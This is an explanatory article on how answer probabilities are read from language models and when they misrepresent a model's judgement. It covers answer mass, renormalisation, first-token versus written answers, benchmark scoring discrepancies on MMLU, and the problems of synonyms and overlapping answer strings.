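# When a measured answer probability misrepresents a language model's judgement

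## How an answer probability is read from a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot writes its reply by repeatedly using these probabilities to pick the next piece. Researchers also use the probabilities directly, by giving the model a question, stopping where the answer should begin, and looking up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of the letters A to D on a multiple-choice test. An answer-probability readout is a procedure that turns these probabilities into a score for each candidate answer.

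Reading an answer probability is convenient because a single run of the model gives a graded number rather than just a word, and researchers don't have to parse prose or collect hundreds of samples. But researchers make half a dozen choices in measuring that number, and most of them can change it. A probability of 0.9 on "Yes" therefore does not necessarily mean "the model is 90 per cent sure", though it is easy to read it that way.

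### From text to probabilities

Models handle text as tokens: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list, the vocabulary. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are usually three different tokens. For the next position in a text, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *JET* (2026), which scores candidate answers by the probability of their text, uses the standard form:

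P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so a higher probability for "Well" leaves less for other tokens, such as "Yes". The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits.

Before applying softmax, the software divides every logit by a setting called temperature, which makes the distribution sharper or flatter. At a temperature of 1, if the logit of "Yes" is 1.1 higher than that of "No", "Yes" is three times as probable. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap doubles to 2.2 and "Yes" is nine times as probable, although the network has computed the same logits. *JET* applies no rescaling, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. To write a whole reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

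A model's likely next words depend on how its developers trained it. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as in an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and good replies, so it tends to answer. A reasoning model has also learned to write out its working first and end it with a special end-of-thinking token before replying. This makes its answer probability harder to read, because the first tokens it writes belong to the working. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) therefore used two methods in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a study of whether language models revise probabilities by Bayes' rule. They read token probabilities from models without reasoning and asked reasoning models for a verbalised probability, which the model writes out as a number.

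Instruction-tuned models also take their input in a chat template, a set of fixed special tokens that mark whose turn it is and where a reply begins. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows one model's template, in which a marker closes the user's turn, a second marker and the word "assistant" open the model's turn, and a line break follows. The token after that line break is the first token of the reply.

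A researcher who controls the input can also write the opening words of the reply, called a prefill, for the model to continue. Guo and colleagues used the prefill "Out of 100 such readers, about " so that the model would naturally continue with a number. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) had already applied the technique to multiple-choice tests.

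### One question, step by step

Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions, and one of their readouts is a good example. A system message tells the model that it is the answerer, names its secret animal, and instructs it to reply with exactly "Yes" or "No". The user's message is the question. For example, the animal could be an otter and the question could be "Does it swim?".

The researcher first writes the prompt, which consists of the question, an instruction about the form of the answer, and the chat template around both. The researcher may then add an answer cue, which is text such as "Answer:" placed just before the point where the probability is read, to make the model more likely to answer immediately. Filbry and colleagues use no answer cue and rely on the instruction alone.

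Then the researcher picks the position at which to read the probability. In the otter case it is the first token of the reply, which is sensible if the reply opens with the answer, but many replies don't. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, measured how two recent models begin their solutions. Gemma4-31B-it put 99.5% of its first-token probability on a single token, and Qwen3.6-27B put 97.4%. When the experimenters forced replies to begin with one of the less likely tokens, the share of correct solutions hardly changed. The high probability of the first token therefore reflected how the model starts a solution and was very little guide to whether the solution would be right.

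The fourth choice is the candidate set, the strings that the researcher counts as possible answers. The model can express the same answer with several different tokens, so the researcher has to add their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 0.54 to "Yes", 0.05 to "yes", 0.01 to "Yes" with a leading space, 0.19 to "No" and 0.01 to "no". The remaining 0.20 is spread over other openings, like "It" and "Otters". Summing the variants gives 0.60 for yes and 0.20 for no. For an answer of several tokens, the researcher multiplies together the probability of each token given the ones before it, and then adds the resulting probabilities of alternative phrasings.

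Last comes renormalisation. If C is the candidate set, the score of answer a is

q(a) = P(a) / Σ P(b), summed over every b in C

The denominator, called the answer mass, is the total probability on the candidate set before rescaling. In the otter example, the answer mass is 0.80, so q(yes) is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

With only two candidates, q(yes) can also be expressed as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)). For q(yes), the answer mass cancels, leaving log(P(yes)/P(no)), which here is log 3, or about 1.1. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure a model's preference by this same quantity, the log-probability of yes minus that of no.

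### Where the rest of the probability goes

That cancellation is convenient, but it hides the total probability the model assigned to yes and no. If the model had assigned 0.0006 to yes and 0.0002 to no, with the other 99.92% on other text, q(yes) would still be 0.75.

Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question ending with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked for a forecast of how many out of a hundred readers would answer correctly if they had seen only a short note on the passage. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, the model gave the letter A a probability that rounds to 1.0, while the five numbers together had an answer mass of about five in a trillion. When allowed to write freely, the model produced "A" and then "50" on the next line, because it was answering the quoted question first. Renormalising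 over the five numbers still gives a forecast whose probabilities sum to 1, despite their tiny original total.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* calls the quantity option mass. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models choose when told to pick one, calls it valid mass, counts a number only if the model stops after it, and reports knowing of no earlier work on number choice that measured it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) calls it coverage. Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a warning sign, while the collective-action study flags any cell below 0.90 and excludes it from analyses that need the full distribution. The two thresholds are not quite comparable, because the collective-action study had access to only the five most probable tokens, which were all that the model's interface returned. A model that spreads its probability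 over many valid numbers can therefore fall below 0.90 in that study even if it is doing the task as asked.

There are also other ways to treat the remainder besides renormalising. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026), which compares a model's answers with the spread of human answers, keeps the remainder in a separate category, OTHER, so that probability on text outside the human answers counts against the model. On the otter question this would give 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) works from the twenty most probable tokens. It assigns any valid option missing from those twenty a capped share of the unseen probability and then rescales. If no valid option has a usable probability, it uses a uniform distribution, so a missing measurement looks like perfect indecision.

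*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of model reliability, uses two first-token definitions of confidence, one of them rescaled over the answer letters. I think using both is a good habit for the field, because the raw number is the probability that the model will write "Yes" next, while the rescaled number is the probability of "Yes" given that the model writes one of the candidate answers. When the answer mass is tiny, the rescaled number describes a case that almost never occurs.

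Low answer mass is a reason for caution, but the renormalised score can still be informative. Guo and colleagues also examined a common confidence score in which a model judges whether its own answer to a trivia question is true. At the point where the score was read, "True" and "False" had a combined median probability of at most about five in a hundred million on three Qwen3 models. Yet the renormalised score ranked right answers above wrong ones 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecast, renormalised in the same way, scored 49% on this ranking measure.

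### What people do with the number

The oldest use of readouts is scoring benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Social scientists use readouts to survey models or to simulate human respondents. *Representational Equality* takes the renormalised distribution over the options of a values question as the simulated answers of a country's people. Readouts also often supply the grades when one model grades another's work. According to Guo and colleagues, AlpacaEval, a widely used grading tool, reads log-probabilities over a fixed set of answers in 12 of its 44 configurations.

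When the candidates are numbers, a researcher can average them, weighting each by q, to get an expected value. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, compared expected values with the cruder rule of taking the most likely option. The study used 11 open models to rate 189 interviews under many combinations of wording, answer format and scoring rule. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in summed symptom scores, and stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5%.

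A readout can also track a model's answer probability as it reasons. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before giving its answer. At each token, they computed the log-odds of yes against no. In their main conditions, the log-odds settled on the model's eventual answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before that answer could be read from the text, whether the answer was right or wrong.

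Researchers who study models' internals also use the answer probability. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the coming answer, from the model's activations. A steering vector is a direction added to those activations to change the model's behaviour. The usual quick test of a steering vector is whether it shifts the answer probability. This test calls for caution, because Zhang and colleagues found that their interventions moved the log-odds locally but did not reliably change the answers the model wrote. Developers can also use the probability in training, by rewarding a model in proportion to the probability it gives a reference answer.

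### One test, three scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU than Meta's paper had reported. MMLU is a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. Three programs were in use, and each calculated scores from the model's probabilities differently.

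The original code, from the Berkeley team that made the test, compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the most probable one as the model's answer. HELM, from Stanford, had the model generate a token and marked the answer wrong unless that token was the correct letter. The Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the full text of the option. Hugging Face illustrates the difference between the first two methods with a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote". HELM would mark this model wrong, but the original code would still award the point if the correct letter was the most probable of the four.

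| Model | HELM | Harness (January 2023) | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.351 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.262 |

LLaMA-65B's score fell by 15 percentage points when the program changed. The ranking also changed, with Falcon-40B first under the Harness and third under the other two programs. The effect was reversed at the bottom of the table, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored barely above the 0.25 expected from random guessing when the code read the probabilities of answer letters, and clearly above it when the code read those of whole answers.

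The prompts also differed slightly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method. The Harness left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. But HELM and the original code also used different prompts, and their scores agreed to within about two and a half points on every model. Scoring complete answers is therefore the more likely cause of the large gaps. Hugging Face thought "open, standardized, and reproducible" benchmarks would serve the leaderboard's users, and EleutherAI's contributors changed the Harness to match the original code.

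Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found MMLU scores hard to compare across reports, and published uniform prompts along with every raw prediction. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* finds that evaluation libraries still differ in prompt wording and temperature, with a default temperature of 0.5 in some and 1.0 in another. However, it also finds that the scores developers report on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, match independent runs.

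### What would count as a judgement

Anyone who claims that a model thinks a statement is true needs at least a working definition of what the answer probability is supposed to measure, whereas a benchmark score requires no theory of belief. A modest definition is that a model's judgement on a question is whatever stable state best explains its answers and decisions on that question across reasonable ways of asking. Whether such a state exists has to be tested, and it may exist for a question about the capital of France but not for one about the next election.

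Researchers disagree about how to define a model's belief and what to call it. *Stream of Belief* (2026) uses the term "belief token" for an average of the model's internal token codes, weighted by their next-token probabilities, which ties belief to the distribution at a single position. Zhang and colleagues make a much narrower claim, writing that they measure probability projected onto specified answers through specified wordings, "not an unrestricted semantic belief distribution".

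Filbry and colleagues asked models to state the probabilities of future events, each in a separate chat, and found that the answers often contradicted each other. Gemini-2.5-Pro put the chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election at 50%, and the chance that somebody other than a Democrat wins it at 55%. It gave a 35% chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance of no blockade or quarantine. The study tested three models on three rules of probability, and in almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios showed some contradiction. When the same questions were asked in sequence in a single chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The researchers conclude that models can apply the elementary rules but lack a persistent common representation across conversations.

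I would not go quite that far on these data. The replies were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and the study counted any deviation, however small, as a violation. Noise around a stable estimate could easily produce answers of 50% and 55%, but it is a much worse explanation for 35% and 88%. Consistency within one chat is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that can see its earlier "50%" can produce a consistent reply by subtraction alone. Whether Gemini had a judgement about Taiwan depends on how much coherence we require of a judgement. A philosopher who thinks belief requires consistency across rewordings will say it had none. Someone who accepts a rough disposition that predicts most of the model's answers can still look for one, but has to report how rough it is.

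### Wrong from the start, or wrong under pressure

A readout can fail even when nobody has tried to raise the number. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, nobody had trained a model or selected a prompt to raise the forecasts, but they were uninformative because the scorer read them at a position where the model's prediction concerned a different question. Better measurement helps with this fault. On three Qwen3 models, the prefilled opening raised the forecasts' ranking score from 49% to 62%, where guessing scores 50%.

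Other readouts work tolerably until somebody uses them as a target. In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a Goodhart failure of a readout, the answer probability loses its link to the model's judgement because somebody selected or trained something to score well on the readout.

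Suppose a researcher tries 500 steering vectors and keeps the one that most increases the probability of "Yes" to some question. A few of the vectors may change how the model judges the matter, while others may simply make "Yes" more likely after any question. Selecting by probability alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Even if the readout agreed well with the model's free answers on ordinary prompts before the search, it may not agree with them under the winning vector, which was chosen because it raised the probability most. A check before the search can expose a badly placed readout, but to catch a Goodhart failure, the researcher has to check again afterwards with the winning vector applied.

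## When the model was not about to give its answer

A researcher who reads the probability of "Yes" at the start of a reply assumes that the reply will start with the answer. Instruction-tuned models often start instead with "Sure", with the first word of an explanation, such as "The", or with a refusal. Reasoning models start with their working. The probabilities at that position are still good predictions of the next token, but most of the probability is on other openings and only a little is on "Yes" or "No". Renormalising over those two words scales their small share up to 100%, which makes it look like a full answer.

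Take a yes-or-no question, with invented numbers for the first token of the reply:

| First token | Probability | Replies with this opening that end in yes |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.55 | 10% |
| "It" | 0.20 | 10% |
| "Yes" | 0.12 | 100% |
| "No" | 0.08 | 0% |
| Other | 0.05 | no clear answer |

The model opens 12% of its replies with "Yes" and 8% with "No", which gives an answer mass of 0.20. Dividing each share by 0.20 gives a readout of 60% yes. Another 75% of replies open with "The" or "It", and nine in ten of those end in no. Across the finished replies, 75.5% answer no (67.5% plus 8%) and 19.5% answer yes (7.5% plus 12%). The written answers therefore favour no by almost four to one, even though the readout favours yes.

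Both figures are correct, but the 60% describes only the replies that open with yes or no, and those replies may not be typical. If a model is asked whether people use only ten per cent of their brains, it might well open with "The idea that" because it is about to disagree.

The possible error is easy to bound. Let m be the answer mass, q the renormalised probability of yes, and r the share of all the other replies that end in yes. If a reply that opens with "Yes" always means yes, and likewise for "No", then

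share of yes answers = m·q + (1 − m)·r

The readout supplies m and q but gives no information about r, which can be anything from 0 to 1. For a readout of 60% yes, this leaves the following room:

| Answer mass | Lowest possible share of yes | Highest possible share of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 54% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 59.4% | 60.4% |

A researcher who reports only the renormalised 60% in effect assumes that r is also 60%, meaning that the opening of a reply carries no information about its answer. That may be nearly true of the recent tuned models in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, whose solutions were correct about equally often whichever opening was forced. But with a base model, the share of correct solutions fell from 70% after the most likely first token to 55% after the twentieth most likely.

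### First tokens against written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two methods disagree on real questions. They used MMLU and 414 questions from OpinionQA, which is built from Pew Research Center public-opinion surveys. Their six instruction-tuned models were Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. For each question, they took the answer letter with the highest first-token probability. They also let the model write a reply and used a trained classifier to determine which option it chose. The mismatch rate is the share of cases in which the two choices differ.

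On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models, but much of the mismatch remained even when the models were told to start with a single letter.

In five of the six models, showing a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" produced more mismatch than the strict instruction did. With the sample, the first-token method picked C for the largest Llama 2 about 85% of the time, up from 32.1% under the strict instruction, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

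Refusals caused a large part of the mismatch on opinion questions. The smallest Llama 2 had the highest refusal rate, 51.4%. Wang and colleagues included the survey's "Refused" option in their candidate set, so the first-token method could in principle have registered a refusal. But a model that declines in prose doesn't start its reply with that option's letter. There was also considerable mismatch among the replies that weren't refusals.

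MMLU has right answers, so there the researchers could compare accuracy as well:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy from first token | Accuracy from written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

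The first-token method underestimated every model's accuracy, by six or seven points where mismatch was high. Averages can hide disagreement on individual questions. The two methods gave Mistral 7B v0.2 almost the same accuracy but disagreed on one question in ten.

The smallest Llama 2 model refused all 895 questions in moral scenarios, an MMLU subject, so its written answers scored zero. The first-token method still returned a letter for each question. An evaluation of what users will get should count the refusals as failures. The letters might be useful for testing whether the model can tell the scenarios apart, but that would require separate evidence that they reflect more than a bias towards one label.

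### Which measure is steadier

Disagreement alone doesn't show which method to trust. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested how much each kind of answer changed when MMLU questions were altered in ways that should not matter. The researchers added typos, swapped words and shuffled the options. They measured the change in answers with entropy, which is zero if a model gives the same answer every time and rises as its answers vary more.

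Shuffling the options made the models' choices least consistent. Under shuffling, Llama 2 7B's first-token choices had an entropy of 1.04, compared with 0.68 for its written answers. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B v0.2, both were 0.52, and under typos its first-token choices were slightly more consistent than its written answers. The gap between the methods followed the mismatch rate, which was 56.8% for Gemma and 10.2% for Mistral. When the first token usually matches the written answer, it makes little difference which one a researcher uses.

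The researchers also tried to improve the first-token method. Llama 2 tends to begin with a space token and Gemma with the word "Answer:", so they also read Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third. This helped slightly. They then applied PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for particular letters and removes it from the probabilities. For Mistral, this improved the first-token answers further. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, where the mismatch exceeded 50%, the written answers still showed less bias towards particular options than the corrected probabilities did. This makes sense, because correcting the letter probabilities can't recover an answer that the model was going to give several words later.

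*Look at the Text* recommends reading the written answer whenever the mismatch rate is unknown. The advice is sound, although the evidence linking robustness to mismatch comes from only four models of one generation. Robustness is also an imperfect measure, because a model that always refuses is perfectly robust. Llama 2 7B's written answers on moral scenarios had a bias score of zero for this reason. Accuracy is better evidence because refusals can only lower it. Gemma's accuracy was 50.8% when measured from its text and 30.2% when measured from its first token.

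Both studies had each model write its single most likely continuation, then compared the option it chose with the readout's top option. They did not test whether an option with a readout of 60% appears in 60% of sampled answers. A mismatch with the most likely continuation can be harmless. Lin gives the example of an option with two spellings, each with probability 0.25, and a rival with one spelling at 0.40. The readout adds the two spellings, so the first option ranks highest at 0.50, but the model's most likely next token belongs to the rival. Over many samples, the first option would come up more often, as the readout indicates.

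### Missing reads

The problem is most extreme with a reasoning model, because its first token is never the answer. Rastogi (2026) encountered this problem in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, which tests whether models' explanations of their choices hold up. In the experiment, a model picks one of four or six candidates and names a fact missing from the profile of one it rejected. The experimenter then adds a sentence supplying that fact and asks the model to choose again. Rastogi recorded the model's choice in free text and used a second prompt, which forced a single-token answer, to measure the probability of each candidate's letter.

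That forced read needed every candidate's letter to appear among the model's most probable tokens. It always worked for four of the six models. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it worked on 0 of 425 rows, because the single token was always the start of a reasoning block. For another model, it worked on 55.4% of rows with four candidates and 32.8% of rows with six. Rastogi attributes this model's failures to how its vocabulary splits text and to the number of candidates, rather than to an unexpected opening. All of the same model's free-text choices were readable.

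For the model with partial coverage, the share of complete reads also varied with the experimental condition. An analyst who drops the incomplete rows may therefore be comparing the conditions on different questions, and this selection alone could produce a difference between conditions. Rastogi checked only one of his comparisons for this bias.

Even complete reads could differ from the model's written answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. After the experimenter added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence, yet the forced probability of the film's letter rose only from 0.055 to 0.079. An irrelevant sentence raised the probability further, to 0.089, without changing the written choice.

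The split also appeared in the pooled results. With six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the written choice more often when Rastogi attached it to the rejected rival than when he attached it to an option the model had not mentioned. The average forced probability moved in the opposite direction. He tested three explanations for the disagreement and found support for none. The forced read used a different prompt from the free-text question, so part of the gap may come from the change of prompt rather than from how the answer was read.

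Researchers usually prevent the model from producing a reasoning block. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, switched reasoning off in the GPT models they tested. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) inserts an empty reasoning block and reads the token after it. That paper uses first-token probabilities to classify what type of reply is coming, so the opening of the reply is the right thing to measure. For a question of substance, both methods measure the answer the model gives without reasoning, which can differ from the answer it would reach after reasoning. Inserted end-of-thinking tokens also have effects of their own, covered later.

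### How much answer mass is enough

Montero-Porras and colleagues also had to decide which incomplete readings to keep. They had seven models play one-shot games, such as choosing how many tokens (0 to 30) to take from a shared pool, and measured how far a pre-filled suggestion moved the probabilities.

They call their threshold of 0.90 conservative, because they would rather discard an undecided model's distribution than rely on one they could see only in part. With this threshold, no unseen answer can have a probability above 0.10. They also never filled in the missing part, which is safer than substituting an even spread, as *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* does.

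However, excluding failed readings will tend to make models look more decisive than they are, because readings are more likely to fail when the model is less decided. This could have only slightly distorted the collective-action study's comparison of four wordings at two suggested values, where only 3 of 56 cells are blank, some perhaps because a request failed. The distortion could be large in a study that lost a third of its cells.

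A low answer mass means the model was probably about to write something else, but the small probabilities can still be informative, as they were for the true-or-false confidence scores described earlier. In another case, Guo and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions from a short note and scored the letters with a space in front, a form the models almost never wrote at that position. The median answer mass was below one in a hundred billion, yet the spaced letters gave the same choice as the unspaced ones on 96% of 240 rows. In a further test of three Qwen3 models, the unspaced choice matched the written letter every time the model wrote one. The tiny probabilities still reflected the models' preferences here, but they did not in the forecasts. We can only tell such cases apart by comparing the scored choices with the written answers or with the truth.

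High answer mass can also mislead, because it shows only that the model is about to write one of the candidate strings, which may not be an answer. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes opened with "A" as an article, as in "A clever question!", and a scorer that checks for the letter A would have counted it. If the candidates share a first token, the total is high but can't distinguish between them, which is a problem with the choice of strings. A reply that opens with "Yes" may later retract it. And if the wording or the labels push the model towards one answer, it can give that answer immediately and with great confidence.

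Even when the model is giving the requested answer, its probabilities may be poor. On the three Qwen3 models, the prefilled opening raised the median probability mass on the five permitted forecasts above 0.999. Guo and colleagues then checked the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, where lower is better. The forecasts averaged 0.2544, slightly worse than the 0.2500 that forecasting 50% every time would have scored. The prefilled opening had improved the forecasts' ranking, but their values were still no more useful than a constant forecast.

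### What it costs to read the text

Sampling full replies avoids assuming that the first token reveals the model's answer, but a researcher then has to identify the option chosen in each reply. Simple rules can do this badly. On the opinion questions in *My Answer is C*, string matching identified the chosen option 55% of the time. A Mistral model used to read the replies was right 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four. Fine-tuning it on 80 labelled replies raised its accuracy to 96%, and using 1,000 raised it to 99%. Instead of labelling replies by hand for fine-tuning, a researcher can use a strong commercial model as the reader, but this costs money and is somewhat less transparent.

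Extraction errors can also change a study's conclusions. In 17.1% of the replies he could check, Rastogi's first parser returned an option that the model had rejected. In one reply, the model answered E and then explained why it had ruled out A, but the parser recorded A. Four of his twelve comparisons passed his test of statistical significance with the corrected parser, whereas six would have passed with the faulty one.

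Longer reasoning makes the answer harder to extract, because a model may mention several options before it settles on one. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of option bias, takes the last explicit answer in the reasoning and, if there is none, falls back on the last valid letter standing alone. If there is no such letter either, it treats the item as unusable. Written answers can therefore be missing, as first-token readings can, and for reasons that may be related to the question. The study also repeated an analysis without the cases in which more than half the answers came from the fallback rule, and the main pattern held.

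Estimating an answer's probability from sampled replies also takes many replies. If a model answers yes 20% of the time, 100 independent samples estimate that share with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and reducing the error to 1 point takes 1,600 samples. Each sample may run to hundreds of tokens, whereas reading the probability directly takes one run of the model. Montero-Porras and colleagues chose probabilities partly to avoid the noise of repeated sampling. This limited them to models whose providers release token probabilities, which ruled out Claude and Gemini.

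Text can also lose information that the probabilities retain. Guo and colleagues compared the forecast in each model's unrestricted reply with the readout after the prefilled opening. Averaged over four models, the written forecasts scored nearly 8 percentage points lower on the ranking measure. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages, so its written forecasts gave almost no basis for ranking them, but the probabilities behind those identical answers still varied between passages.

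## Which strings count as the answer, and where the answer ends

Even when a model is about to answer, the researcher has to decide which strings to count as the answer. A readout that leaves out a spelling or a synonym, such as "Correct" for "Yes", underestimates the answer's probability.

One answer can also be the start of another. Many models write 12 as the token "1" followed by the token "2", so the probability of the token "1" includes cases where the answer is 12. A readout that counts all of it towards the answer 1 overstates that answer's probability. Either mistake can change which answer ranks first, even though the model's probabilities haven't changed.

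### Synonyms and missing probability

Adding up the probabilities of variants in capitals and spacing is easy, but nobody can list every synonym. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Their example asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model's natural answer is "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, and any probability on "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath". "Puddle" may then score higher because it is a more common word. Similarly, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first when the other option read "U.S. of A.".

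Their remedy divides the probability of each option y by its probability after a short neutral cue, such as "the answer is:".

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | cue)

"Whirlpool bath" is improbable after almost any text, so its probability is small with or without the question, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how much the question raised it. With the largest GPT-3, scoring answers by this ratio increased accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on ARC Easy, another set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%.

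To test whether competition was the cause, the researchers reversed the questions in COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. In the original version, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores the same continuation, "the bar closed", after each reason, so the options no longer compete.

Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason raw probabilities did worse than the ratio, but their results support this only weakly. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of raw probabilities by an average of 0.7 percentage points across eight models, and lowered it for three of them. The ratio had gained 2.9 points on the original questions. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide part of the effect, but the ratio may also help for reasons that have little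 to do with synonyms.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, objected that nobody had measured the competition itself. They couldn't list every synonym either, but they found a limit on the damage. Synonyms can hold no more than the probability missing from the listed options, which is 1 minus the answer mass. The missing probability therefore can't change the winner if

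1 − answer mass < P(top option) − P(second option)

Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for that answer would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

In a test of six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, the answer mass was close to 100% for every model when the prompt listed the options with letters and included one worked example. With instruction-tuned models and two examples, synonyms could have changed at most 5% of the predictions.

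Accuracy did not always rise with the answer mass. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.98 for the two strongest models but −0.84 for GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B. These two base models tended to do best when the prompt didn't show the options, although they then put very little probability on the options. The ratio always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, but it usually reduced the accuracy of the strongest models. It also lowers the score of an option that is the right answer to many different questions, because such an option has a high probability after the neutral cue.

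Chat models are instruction-tuned and benchmarks usually list the options, so synonyms now matter mainly when the model hasn't seen the candidate strings, as when a study asks an open question and scores a handful of possible answers. The inequality is useful there too. In the otter example, "Yes" alone had a probability of 0.54 and "No" had 0.19. The gap of 0.35 is larger than the 0.27 probability of all other strings combined, so no missing spelling or synonym could have put no ahead. The exact score for yes still depends on which variants the researcher adds.

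### When one answer begins another

Wiegreffe and colleagues assume that no option is the beginning of another. If one is, a readout can count the same probability twice.

A hypothetical model writes numbers digit by digit. Its first token is "1" with probability 0.6 and "2" with probability 0.4. After "1", it writes "2" with probability 0.8 and stops with probability 0.2. After an initial "2" or after "12", it always stops.

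| Answer | Scored without an ending | Probability of stopping there | Scored as a complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

When the scored strings don't include an ending, the answer 1 gets the highest score, 0.60, although the model gives that answer only 12% of the time. The three scores add up to 1.48 because the 0.48 for replies of "12" counts towards both 12 and 1. A total above one is a warning, but renormalisation removes it by rescaling the scores to 41%, 32% and 27%. The expected value calculated from these is 4.8 instead of 6.7.

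The table also contains the solution. Every reply that opens with the string s either ends the answer there or continues into a different answer. The probability of the complete answer is therefore

P(s is the whole answer) = P(s) × P(end | s)

P(end | s) = 1 − Σ P(t | s), summed over every token t that would extend s into another answer

Whether two answers overlap depends on their tokens, not their letters. "Not" begins with the letters of "No", but many vocabularies have a separate token for "Not", whose probability doesn't count towards "No". "No doubt" is a worse problem, because it usually starts with the token "No" but means yes. With numbers, 1 and 12 don't overlap if the model has a single token for 12. Montero-Porras and colleagues, whose models chose numbers from 0 to 30, therefore checked in each response whether the model had written a two-digit number as one token or two.

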